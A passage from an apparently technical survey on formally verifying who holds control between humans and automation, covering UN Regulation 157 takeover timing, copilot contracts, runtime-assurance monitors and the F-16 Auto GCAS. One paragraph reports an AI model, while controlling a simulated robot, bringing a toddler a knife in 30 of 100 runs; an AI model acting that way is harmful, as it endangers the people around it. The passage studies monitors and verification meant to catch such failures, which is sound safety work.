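In one test, a self-driving school bus had to visit three stops between 8:30 and 9:00, but the only route to one of them passed through a zone closed until 9:00. ChatGPT-4o answered that the mission was feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 answered that it might be. The filter rejected all three models' translations.

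The filter can reject a feasible mission because it sometimes replaces a condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. For example, "stay out of this area until you reach the goal" becomes "stay out of this area for the whole mission, and reach the goal". This replacement cut the planning time for one 30-second mission from 286 seconds to 41. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also accept an impossible mission if each part is achievable separately but not in combination.

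The filter also does not check that the formula means what the operator said. ChatGPT-4o's formula made the closed zone narrower than it was on the map and, taken literally, left a way around the zone. The filter still rejected the mission, possibly because it had the map as well. If a mistranslation describes a feasible mission, the vehicle may carry out something the operator never asked for.

### When the human doesn't respond as assumed

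These methods all depend on the human's response, but they fail in different ways when that response is unexpected. If the driver in Li and colleagues' method takes one step longer than T to respond, the car may already be in an unsafe state, and the method doesn't specify what the car should do until the driver responds. In the drone model, an operator who takes worse pictures than expected makes the mission longer, but one who chooses different roads may send the drone into a restricted zone.

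The cost-based rule can recommend the wrong action if it relies on a wrong estimate of how likely an override is to succeed. In the numerical example with *d* at 0.6, an override saved 0.15 on average, assuming a success probability of 0.75. If the true probability is 0.4, the same override loses 0.06 on average, and leaving the machine in control would have been better.

One remedy is to treat the driver's silence as a possible move by the surroundings, and add the earlier rule that the machine begins a safe stop if nobody answers in time. The algorithm would then have to find a stop that works without the driver's help, or show that none exists. This protects against a driver who doesn't respond, but not against one who takes the wheel and steers into another car.

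The automation can also protect against bad driving only if it can override the driver. Li and colleagues ruled out overriding, but *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) allows it. The controller can leave the driver alone, give advice or intervene, and its synthesis uses a driver model learned from data. The guarantee covers all "admissible" human behaviour, so it doesn't apply if a driver does something the learned model leaves out.

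## Takeover requests in automated cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already requires cars with automated lane keeping systems to stop safely if nobody responds to a takeover request. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver may be able to use the car's screens for other things, but must stay available to take over. The original rules limited these systems to 60 km/h, while the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The times below come from that version. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises a later supplement on lane changes and the system's status after an engine start.

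### From demand to standstill

A handover to the driver normally begins with a **transition demand**, the system's request that the driver take over. When it must come depends on the cause:

- Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must come early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver never responds.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must come as soon as the system detects the event.
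- After a failure that affects the system's ability to meet the rules, it must come immediately.

The system keeps driving during a takeover request. It gives a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and suspends entertainment on the car's screens. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel.

If the driver still doesn't respond, the system begins a **minimum risk manoeuvre**. It must wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand before doing so, unless there is a severe failure. It then turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until the next engine start.

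Touching the wheel isn't enough to take over. During a demand or a manoeuvre, the driver has three ways to do it:

- Take hold of the wheel while the system confirms that the driver is attentive. One sign is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or turning the head towards the driving task.
- Override the steering, brakes or accelerator while holding the wheel. A steering input counts only above a threshold of force and duration.
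- Use the off switch. It needs protection against accidental use, such as a double press, and the driver must be in control of the steering at the time.

The regulation's introduction states that the driver can always override the system, but the detailed rules contain exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the risk of a collision has passed. It may also weaken or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. The formula AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X human, which was true of the toy system with a disconnect button, is therefore false for a car that uses these exceptions.

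### The procedure as a timed automaton

A **timed automaton** is a state machine with clocks that all run at the same rate. A move can have a **guard**, a condition on the clocks that must be true for the move to happen. A state can have an **invariant**, a condition that must stay true while the system is in that state, so an invariant can force a move that a guard would only permit. Clock values vary continuously, but Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that they fall into finitely many groups that behave alike, so a tool such as UPPAAL can still search every case.

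The takeover procedure needs five states and one clock, *x*, which starts from zero at each demand. This version leaves out severe failures and emergency manoeuvres.

| State | Who drives | Invariant | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| manual | Driver | None | auto, if the driver switches the system on |
| auto | System | None | demand, setting *x* to 0; manual, on a valid takeover |
| demand | System | *x* ≤ *L* | manual, on a valid takeover; stopping, if *x* ≥ 10 |
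| stopping | System | None | manual, on a valid takeover; parked, at standstill |
| parked | Nobody | None | manual, if the driver starts driving |

*L* is the longest time that the system may wait for the driver, and the designer has to choose it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) on a road with no hard shoulder. The driver never takes over, and the system starts the manoeuvre as early as it can and brakes at 3 m/s².

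| Time | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The demand begins | 0 m |
| 4 s | The system escalates the warning | 120 m |
| 7 s | The driver's knee knocks the wheel, and the system keeps control | 210 m |
| 10 s | The minimum risk manoeuvre begins | 300 m |
| 20 s | The car is at a standstill and the system switches off | 450 m |

This car would have to begin the demand at least 450 metres before a planned exit. Each extra second of waiting before the manoeuvre would add 30 metres.

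If roadworks block the lane and the system detects them only 200 metres ahead, the car will reach them in under seven seconds, before the manoeuvre may begin. The demand gives the driver a chance to take over, but the system has to prevent the collision by braking as part of its normal driving, whether or not the driver answers.

The automaton contains no speeds or distances, so these figures come from a separate calculation. To prove that the car stops before the exit, an engineer would need a **hybrid automaton**, in which quantities such as speed change continuously according to equations. No algorithm can answer such questions for every hybrid automaton, so engineers use restricted models or approximations.

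### Checking three properties

The property that a moving car always has a controller is written G (moving → (h ∨ m)), where h means that the driver has control and m that the system does. The automaton satisfies this property because it is defined to have a controller in every state except parked. The result therefore doesn't show whether a real car could have a gap between the system releasing control and the driver taking it.

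The regulation deals with that gap by tying most takeovers to the steering wheel. If a driver brakes hard with both hands off the wheel, the braking overrides the system's control of speed, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand. If it switched off instead, nobody would be steering. A model of this needs separate holders for steering and speed, just as a model of the Nagoya accident needed separate holders for the elevators and the stabiliser, although the split in the car is deliberate.

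**A manoeuvre follows an unanswered demand within the limit.** The formula is G (start → F[0,*L*] (manual ∨ stopping)), where "start" marks the beginning of a demand. The invariant guarantees this. The manoeuvre can begin after ten seconds at the earliest, but Regulation No. 157 sets no general latest time. It requires a manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over during the "transition phase", which it defines as the duration of the demand. The demand ends only when the system switches off or the manoeuvre begins. Without a number for *L*, the rule is a liveness property, so a car that has waited an hour has not yet violated it. Planned events are an exception, because the car has to stop before it reaches them.

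Choosing *L* badly can also produce a false proof. If an engineer sets it to 9, the system can't stay in the demand state beyond nine seconds but can't begin the manoeuvre before ten. The only move left is the driver's takeover, so the model forces the driver to respond. UPPAAL would report no deadlock, since a move is still available, and would confirm that every driver takes over within nine seconds. Checking EF stopping, which tests whether the manoeuvre can ever happen, would reveal the mistake.

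**An accidental touch doesn't count as a takeover.** The formula is G ((m ∧ X h) → valid), where "valid" means that the driver used one of the three methods. It too is true by construction, because the automaton has no transition for an accidental touch. A useful check would model the sensors and allow any readings that a knee against the wheel might produce. The model checker could then search for a combination that the system mistakes for a takeover, such as pressure on the wheel while the driver glances at the road. Engineers would still have to test whether the real sensors can give those readings.

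### A two-second handover formula

*Formal Analysis of Non-functional Properties for a Cooperative Automotive System* (2018) includes a timed rule for returning control to a driver. The study used two tools, Simulink Design Verifier and UPPAAL-SMC. The second is a version of UPPAAL that estimates probabilities from simulated runs, so it doesn't search every state. If a vehicle is driving automatically and receives no message for a certain time, it should change to manual mode within a set time. With shorter labels, the formula is:

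G ((G[0,200] auto ∧ ¬message) → F[0,2000] user control)

The times appear to be in milliseconds. By the usual reading of the operators, the first interval applies only to "auto", so the car must have been in automatic mode for 200 milliseconds, but the message needs to be absent only at a single instant. Adding brackets around "auto ∧ ¬message" would make the formula match the written description. The two-second deadline would then run from the start of the period without a message, leaving at most 1.8 seconds after the system can detect that the 200 milliseconds have passed.

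The formula also has no condition about the driver. A car that switches to manual mode while the driver is asleep satisfies it. Regulation No. 157 would instead have the car keep driving for ten seconds and then stop safely, which violates the formula. Verifying the formula would therefore show that the mode changes on time, but the rule would still be unsuitable for a driver who had stopped watching the road.

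*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes timed automata for modelling the rules of the road as well. These rules cover how a car behaves towards other traffic, but not takeovers.

### Responding in time and being fit to drive

The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, meaning the first deliberate movement of the wheel or a pedal. How well the person drives afterwards needs a separate measure.

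The ten-second minimum is several times longer than the reaction times that Li and colleagues cited, but a driver watching a film has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing and decide how to respond. Drivers may also react quickly without solving the problem, as some pilots did when the autopilot disconnected in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator.

The deadline formula does not capture this distinction. It holds as soon as the automaton enters the manual state, even if the driver then swerves into the next lane. A proof that also covered the driving would need a model of what the driver does after taking over, and an assumption that real drivers behave like the model.

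Driver monitoring makes it possible to prove properties of the driver's state as well as of timing. The system must start a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. When the driver is deemed unavailable, the system gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must start a transition demand.

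These limits can add up to 55 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the system may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, another 15 to begin the demand and at least ten more to begin the manoeuvre. At 108 km/h, the car would travel 1,650 metres before it started to stop. A system that tracks closed eyes would probably react sooner. The car keeps driving itself throughout, so the delay is dangerous mainly if something happens that the system can't handle.

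Monitoring at the moment of takeover is more directly useful. If a driver only takes hold of the wheel during a takeover demand, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, which should prevent a handover to someone half asleep. But a driver can look at the road ahead without noticing a motorcycle alongside. The sensors measure where the driver is looking, and the proof has to assume that gaze is good enough evidence that the driver is ready to drive.

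### The UN's newer rules for automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted on 24 June 2026 for a broader set of rules that cover fully automated driving. One version of these rules is UN Regulation No. 185. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two types of system under the rules, one that needs a "fallback user" who can take over when asked and one that doesn't. If the fallback user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

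Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries and organisations party to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

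The new rules depend less on fixed tests and pass marks than on monitoring cars on the road and on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer could include a model-checking result in its safety case. But the handover rules still have gaps that matter for timed-automaton models. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a set of amendments that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in September and October 2026. According to one of them, the text doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, so a modeller wouldn't know when to set the clock to zero. The proposal would specify that an early notice to get ready doesn't start the procedure.

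Another proposal would require the system to cancel the handover and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if the user is still not "suitably engaged" when the available time runs out. The same group wants a stricter definition of that phrase, which would require the user to be physically able to reach the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover, making it closer to a test of driving than a check on gaze.

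The group also proposes a gradual transfer, in which the system reduces its control as the user takes over and increases it again if the car begins to respond unsafely. This would let the system use the person's driving as evidence of readiness. It would also break the rule against two holders by design, and the driver would not be guaranteed control until the transfer was complete. To verify this design, an engineer would have to replace the single move from "demand" to "manual" with a period of shared control, and specify how unsafe the car's response must be before the system may take control back.

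## Robots and software copilots under a human's final authority

The machines in the earlier examples mostly switched between a few modes. A software copilot that diagnoses faults and proposes landing sites uses a larger program to make its decisions. If that program consists of readable rules, engineers can translate it for a model checker and prove properties of the decisions themselves.

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software copilot for short passenger flights over cities. The copilot is written in Soar, a system for building rule-based agents that imitates the structure of human cognition. One rule proposes take-off if the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. The division of roles comes from crew resource management, the teamwork training that airline pilots receive. The pilot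 in command listens to the other crew member but has the final say.

The study covers two contingencies:

- **Unreliable sensor**: Tall buildings degrade the GPS signal. The copilot notices that the GPS position differs from those given by the lidar and the inertial unit, works out the position without GPS and tells the pilot. The pilot accepts or rejects the diagnosis.
- **Aborted landing**: The pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The copilot calculates routes to other sites and presents the best one with its reasons. The pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives and picks one.

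### A contract for the copilot and one for the pilot

**Assume-guarantee reasoning** splits a proof about a system into proofs about its parts. Each part has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Engineers prove that the contracts together imply the property they want, then prove separately that each part meets its contract. The first proof doesn't depend on how the parts work inside, which helps contain state explosion.

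Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the team in AADL, a language for the architecture of embedded systems, and wrote the contracts in AGREE, an add-on that passes them to a model checker. The copilot's contract for choosing the active position sensor has three cases:

1. If the copilot recommended no sensor at the previous step, the active sensor stays the same.
2. Otherwise, if the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the recommended sensor becomes active.
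3. In every other case, the active sensor stays the same.

The pilot also has a contract, which requires answering "agree" or "disagree" about a sensor if and only if the copilot reported that sensor as unreliable one step earlier. The paper puts the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can specify a person the way they would a component. It suggests testing these requirements in a simulator and enforcing some through the display, such as by greying out the abort command except during landing.

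AGREE proved that the contracts imply a list of properties for the team. The most informative is that if the GPS is both active and unreliable, at least one of three conditions holds: the pilot disagreed with the diagnosis, the GPS was still reliable at the previous step, or no reliable sensor was available then. The proof is short enough to do by hand and starts by assuming that none of these conditions holds.

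1. The GPS was already unreliable at the previous step, so the pilot must answer now. The answer isn't "disagree", so it is "agree".
2. A reliable sensor was available, so the copilot recommended one, and it wasn't the GPS.
3. If the GPS was active, the pilot's agreement replaces it with the recommended sensor. If another sensor was active, the only possible change is to the recommended one. Either way, the GPS isn't active now, which contradicts the starting point.

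Step 1 depends entirely on the pilot. If the pilot says nothing, the copilot's contract requires it to keep using the GPS, even though a good sensor is available. The team is then unsafe, although the copilot has broken no rule. The proof therefore depends partly on the pilot answering every alert within one step. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late or missing responses to future work.

The list of team properties also includes "The operator responds to unreliable sensor alerts." This property follows immediately from the pilot's contract, so proving it provides no evidence about pilots.

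The pilot's contract requires the pilot to answer, but the answer need not be correct. Another property on the list requires that the active sensor not change if the pilot disagrees, so a pilot who wrongly rejects the diagnosis leaves the faulty GPS active. How this authority affects safety depends on whether the pilot or the copilot is more often right about sensors.

The copilot can be wrong because it counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close enough to at least one other sensor's. If two sensors drifted together, they would pass and the accurate third one would fail. The copilot would then recommend a bad sensor without violating any contract.

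### From the contract to the program

The second half of the argument must show that the Soar program meets its contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a translator that turns Soar rules into a model for nuXmv, the successor to NuSMV. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. For one query, nuXmv verified that the copilot doesn't change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

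That formula captures the intent of the contract but doesn't match it exactly. The team had designed the contracts and the program in parallel, and the program did not represent a recommended sensor. It also didn't check that the new sensor was reliable, which step 2 of the proof assumes. A pilot could therefore agree to drop the GPS and get another faulty sensor. The team found this mismatch when they mapped the contracts onto the program.

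They list nine faults: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. Two of the design faults directly concerned the pilot's authority. The program had no response to the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because the interface software was handling that, and the program also missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing.

The pilot's requirements were faulty because the modelled pilot chose a landing site one step after the options were ready, which was too late. Engineers can fix the requirements by editing a line of the contract, but this won't make a real pilot choose faster.

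The most dangerous translation fault was assigning the wrong types to some Soar variables, which have no declared types. As a result, nuXmv proved properties that should have failed. The researchers became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately. Rodrigues's drone model had a similar problem, where a flag that never became true let most of its formulas pass. An easy way to test for both problems is to ask the checker to prove something known to be false.

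Some of the query patterns are also weaker than they look. For unusual situations, the paper lists F (X p → q), which it describes as "next p leads to q". This formula is true of any run in which p is false at some step after the first, whether or not q ever holds. The paper also lists a much better pattern, G (p → F q), which the researchers used to check that the copilot marks the sensor as unreliable whenever the GPS error exceeds its limit.

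The queries also relied on an input template, which restricted the model to flight behaviour taken from a simulator. Without the template, nuXmv returned counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or the sensors recovered before the copilot had diagnosed them. The template rightly excluded the first case, which is absurd, but the second could plausibly happen, since a GPS signal can come and go between tall buildings.

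### Checking what an agent chooses, given what it believes

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for verifying **belief-desire-intention agents** without modelling the aircraft. These agents are programs that keep explicit lists of beliefs (information that may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals they are pursuing now). The program's plans determine what it does based on these lists. A separate control system carries out the decisions, and control engineers analyse that system by other means.

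Dennis and colleagues prove G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that", rather than G ¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Unlike K, the operator for knowledge, B can apply to things that are false. The proof therefore shows that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. It doesn't cover the effects of the agent's decisions on the world.

Dennis and colleagues defend this narrower aim by pointing out that such an agent often replaces a human operator, so a regulator may want to know whether it would make the same decisions as a person with the same sensor readings. Dennis and colleagues also doubt that anyone can guarantee effects in the real world, because such a guarantee depends on assumptions so deep in a model that even its builders may not notice them.

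They paraphrase the formula G B ¬bad as saying that the agent never believes something bad happens, but that is the looser formula G ¬B bad. An agent with no information about its fuel satisfies the looser version because it has no belief either way. G B ¬bad requires the agent to believe that nothing bad happens, and is the safer requirement.

The method has four main steps:

1. Read the agent's program to find every perception it can respond to.
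2. Have the model checker try every combination of these perceptions, including ones that the real world may never produce.
3. Where the result is too weak, add assumptions about the surroundings as separate logical statements and derive stronger properties from them.
4. If there are several agents, check each one alone and combine the results by assume-guarantee reasoning.

This method would make "the GPS never recovers before the diagnosis" a premise that a reviewer could reject, whereas in the Soar study it was part of the template. The drawback is a larger search, since the checker has to cover every combination of inputs.

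Where possible, Dennis and colleagues check the program itself. A tool such as Java Pathfinder runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine that explores all the program's possible executions. This removes the need for a translated model and avoids the kind of fault that made false properties pass, but it is typically much slower than ordinary model checking. Dennis and colleagues apply the approach to urban search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control.

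A belief-based proof of the pilot's authority depends on how the engineer words the rule. Suppose the copilot must obey G (B refused → ¬switch). If the pilot's refusal gets lost, the copilot doesn't believe that the pilot refused, and it can change sensors without violating the rule. G (switch → B approved) is better because a lost message then prevents the change. Neither rule protects against a copilot that wrongly believes it has approval.

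### Who decides when a robot fails

For robots that work with people, engineers must first determine which authority rules to write. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers into 21 subcategories, then tested the scheme on 448 more from other sources. They separate the allocation of authority during operation from permanent limits on that allocation, such as a human's power to shut the robot down.

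In their analysis, authority changes hands during a failure. The robot detects the problem and puts itself in a safe state, the human usually chooses the response, and both carry it out. The requirements have to specify who stabilises the robot, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what happens next. One could formalise the sequence like this, with a one-second limit as an example:

| Stage | Who leads | Possible rule |
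|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault and stabilise | Robot | G (fault → F[0,1] safe) |
| Choose the response | Human | G ((safe ∧ X ¬safe) → chosen) |
| Resume automatic work | Both | G ((safe ∧ X auto) → restart) |

The last rule follows an industrial robot standard in the collection, which requires a deliberate restart from outside the shared workspace. A robot that recovers and resumes work on its own would violate this requirement.

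The first rule conflicts with a human's right to take over at any moment. If an operator takes manual control half a second after the fault and keeps it, the robot never enters its safe state, which violates the rule. Changing "safe" to "safe ∨ human" resolves the conflict in the operator's favour. The alternative is to make the operator wait until the robot is stable.

Mavridou and colleagues' descriptions support both choices. In one, the human can override or shut down the robot "at any time", which corresponds to AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X human. In another, human override is the last layer of control when automatic safeguards fail, which requires ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X human only in those states. A car that suppresses a driver's input to avoid a collision, as UN Regulation No. 157 allows, could satisfy the second version but not the first. Experts the researchers interviewed also described situations in which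 a robot must temporarily supersede a human, especially under time pressure.

Few written requirements deal with these cases, and engineers can't verify a rule that hasn't been written down. Of the 448 requirements in the second collection, four concern override or shutdown, three concern starting or restarting the system, and one concerns recovery from failure. Mavridou and colleagues call this a genuine gap in specifications, but the evidence is mixed. The first collection, which drew more heavily on official standards, had eleven requirements on override and eleven on recovery, so part of the difference may come from the choice of documents. A single well-written override rule can also matter more than dozens about displays.

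This group still has to turn the categories into patterns that a tool can check. Other researchers have begun to work on verifying the interaction itself. RoboScene, which Mavridou and colleagues cite, is a diagram notation for formally verifying scenarios between humans and robots.

### When a neural network makes the decision

The Soar translator works because each rule names its conditions, and Dennis and colleagues can check beliefs because the program stores them as explicit data. An engineer can also inspect a neural network's weights, but none of them is labelled "the pilot refused", so an engineer who wants to check G (B refused → ¬switch) has nothing in the network to match to "B refused". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to apply formal methods to robots controlled by neural networks, and describes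 guarantees about the robots' behaviour as a potential benefit of the newer methods.

Without a readable program, researchers mostly have to run the system many times and count its failures. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had five of Anthropic's Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations designed to expose failures. The models nearly always behaved well when they responded to the same situations in text, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Testing like this can reveal such a problem but can't rule it out. A model with no failures in 100 independent runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to the situations tested.

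One way around the problem is to have the network write a program and then verify the program. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes the rise of "agentic robotics", in which advanced AI agents write interpretable code for robots. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds a model checker, which searches behaviours generated by a language model for violations of safety rules. The system turns each counterexample into written feedback, which changes the written contract for the robot's skill but not the network's weights. On a wheeled robot and a quadcopter, the system reached 97% compliance with the formal rules. The remaining 3% would matter less if the robot ran only behaviours that had passed the check.

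NVIDIA's OpenShell group, which works on confining AI agents, addressed this subject in an August 2026 note, *Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?* *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026), the group's next work on formal methods, concerns changes to software agents' permissions, which are already written as explicit rules.

A robot's physical actions are harder to govern this way, because the rules refer to things the robot must first recognise. A model checker can prove that a generated program never hands a knife to anyone it has classified as a child. If a neural network does the classifying, the proof doesn't cover a toddler the network mistakes for an adult. Engineers can leave the network unverified and put a safety monitor around it, but the monitor must also be able to recognise the toddler.

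## Monitors that take control or block actions while a system runs

A monitor can keep a controller safe even if nobody can prove anything about that controller. The usual design is the **Simplex architecture**, which combines an unverified primary controller, a simple trusted backup controller and a monitor that selects which controller's commands reach the machine. The primary controller has authority until it proposes an unsafe command. The monitor then overrides it and switches to the backup. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) examines this way of combining learned controllers with traditional ones.

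**Run-time assurance** is the general name for systems that alter unsafe commands during operation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. That controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, and engineers can change it without repeating the proof. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the safety guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the monitor's decision logic run correctly.

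### When the monitor must switch

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before a rule is broken, while the system is still in a **recoverable** state, which is one from which the backup can keep it safe. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. If the backup brakes at *b* m/s², a car moving at *v* m/s needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. With the wall *d* metres away, the state is recoverable if *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*).

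The monitor predicts the state the car would reach after one more step of the proposed command, and allows the command only if that state is recoverable too. Otherwise it brakes. It has to predict a step ahead because the primary controller stays in control until the next check. A car that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because allowed commands lead only to recoverable states and braking from a recoverable state keeps the car safe by definition.

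Suppose the monitor checks every half second, the brakes provide 5 m/s², and the primary controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Predicted state after the next step | Stopping distance from there | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 20 m/s | 49.75 m away at 21 m/s | 44.1 m | Allow |
| 0.5 s | 49.75 m | 21 m/s | 39 m away at 22 m/s | 48.4 m | Brake |

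The car stops 5.65 metres from the wall. A monitor that checked only the current state would have allowed the second acceleration, because the 44.1 metres needed to stop was less than the 49.75 metres left, and the car would have hit the wall at almost 10 m/s.

Delay can also cause a crash. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6.3 metres before it starts to slow, which is more than the remaining margin. The prediction has to include this delay and assume a braking force the car can achieve on a wet road.

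The switching condition is easy to reverse by mistake. In one example, Hobbs and colleagues describe a backup that takes over near the edge of the safe region, but the inequality they print would activate it everywhere else instead. The condition is correct in their algorithms.

Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut of shrinking the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one step, then switching to the backup when the system leaves the smaller region. Engineers can work out the recoverable region in advance, or have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every check. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), fixed regions need little computing but make the monitor intervene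 too readily, while predictions made during operation avoid this but need more computing.

### When control returns

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. Suppose it does so as soon as the primary controller's command passes the test. In the car example, the monitor brakes for three seconds, until the car is 9.25 metres from the wall and moving at 6 m/s. The command to accelerate now passes the test, so the primary controller accelerates for half a second, and the monitor has to brake again. This repeated switching, called **chattering**, wears out equipment and is unpleasant for passengers.

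A **latched** monitor avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, for example that the car has stopped or a human has assessed the problem. Another approach replaces the switch with a filter that changes each command only as much as is needed to keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues say such filters eliminate chattering but usually need more computing power. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters and favours Simplex for machines with limited computing resources.

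### A fighter aircraft that takes over from its pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

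Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the unverified primary controller. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow, compares it with a digital terrain map, and takes over when the path would come too close to the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas details*, an online explanation of such systems, describes a buffer of a couple of hundred feet to allow for map errors and software delays.

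The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger. It doesn't act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery.
2. **Do not interfere.** The system must leave pilots free to fly low, fight and fly in close formation. It doesn't act during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.
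3. **Prevent collisions.**

According to the FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction*, preventing collisions is the ground collision avoidance system's lowest priority, so the system does nothing unless intervening is sure to help. The designers' rule is therefore closer to G ((threat ∧ healthy ∧ ¬inhibited ∧ ¬override) → recovery) than to G ¬crash, and an aircraft can fly into the ground without violating it. Here "inhibited" covers landings, refuelling and similar cases.

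False alarms are the reason for the order. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose all its protection. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground from various angles and pull up at the limit of their comfort. From the results, they derived a rule that the system may take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds. When the US Navy tested a similar system on older F/A-18s, one squadron flew 16 missions to look for false alarms, The Defense Post reported.

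Auto GCAS ends the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. If the pilot is still unconscious, nobody is then flying the F-16, which can't stop and wait as a car can. The system takes over again only if another collision is imminent.

The system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force article. If those recoveries were independent, the failure rate in similar conditions was below about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. The system entered service in 2014. By April 2022, the Air Force Safety Center credited it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* gives Lockheed Martin's lower count of 11 F-16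 pilots and one F-22 pilot.

Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, and a list of saves omits any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The FAA VAIL Project supplies the missing information, stating that F-16s with Auto GCAS have had no accidents of this type since the system arrived. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that such accidents had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

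### Who may override the monitor

The pilot and Auto GCAS can each take control from the other. Mercier and colleagues' Petri net represents this as the competitive state, which Tessier and Dehais count as a potential conflict. No conflict arises while the pilot is unconscious. But the Air Force says that spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose track of which way is up, was the most common cause of the dangerous situations that led to Auto GCAS saves. A disoriented pilot could interrupt a correct recovery.

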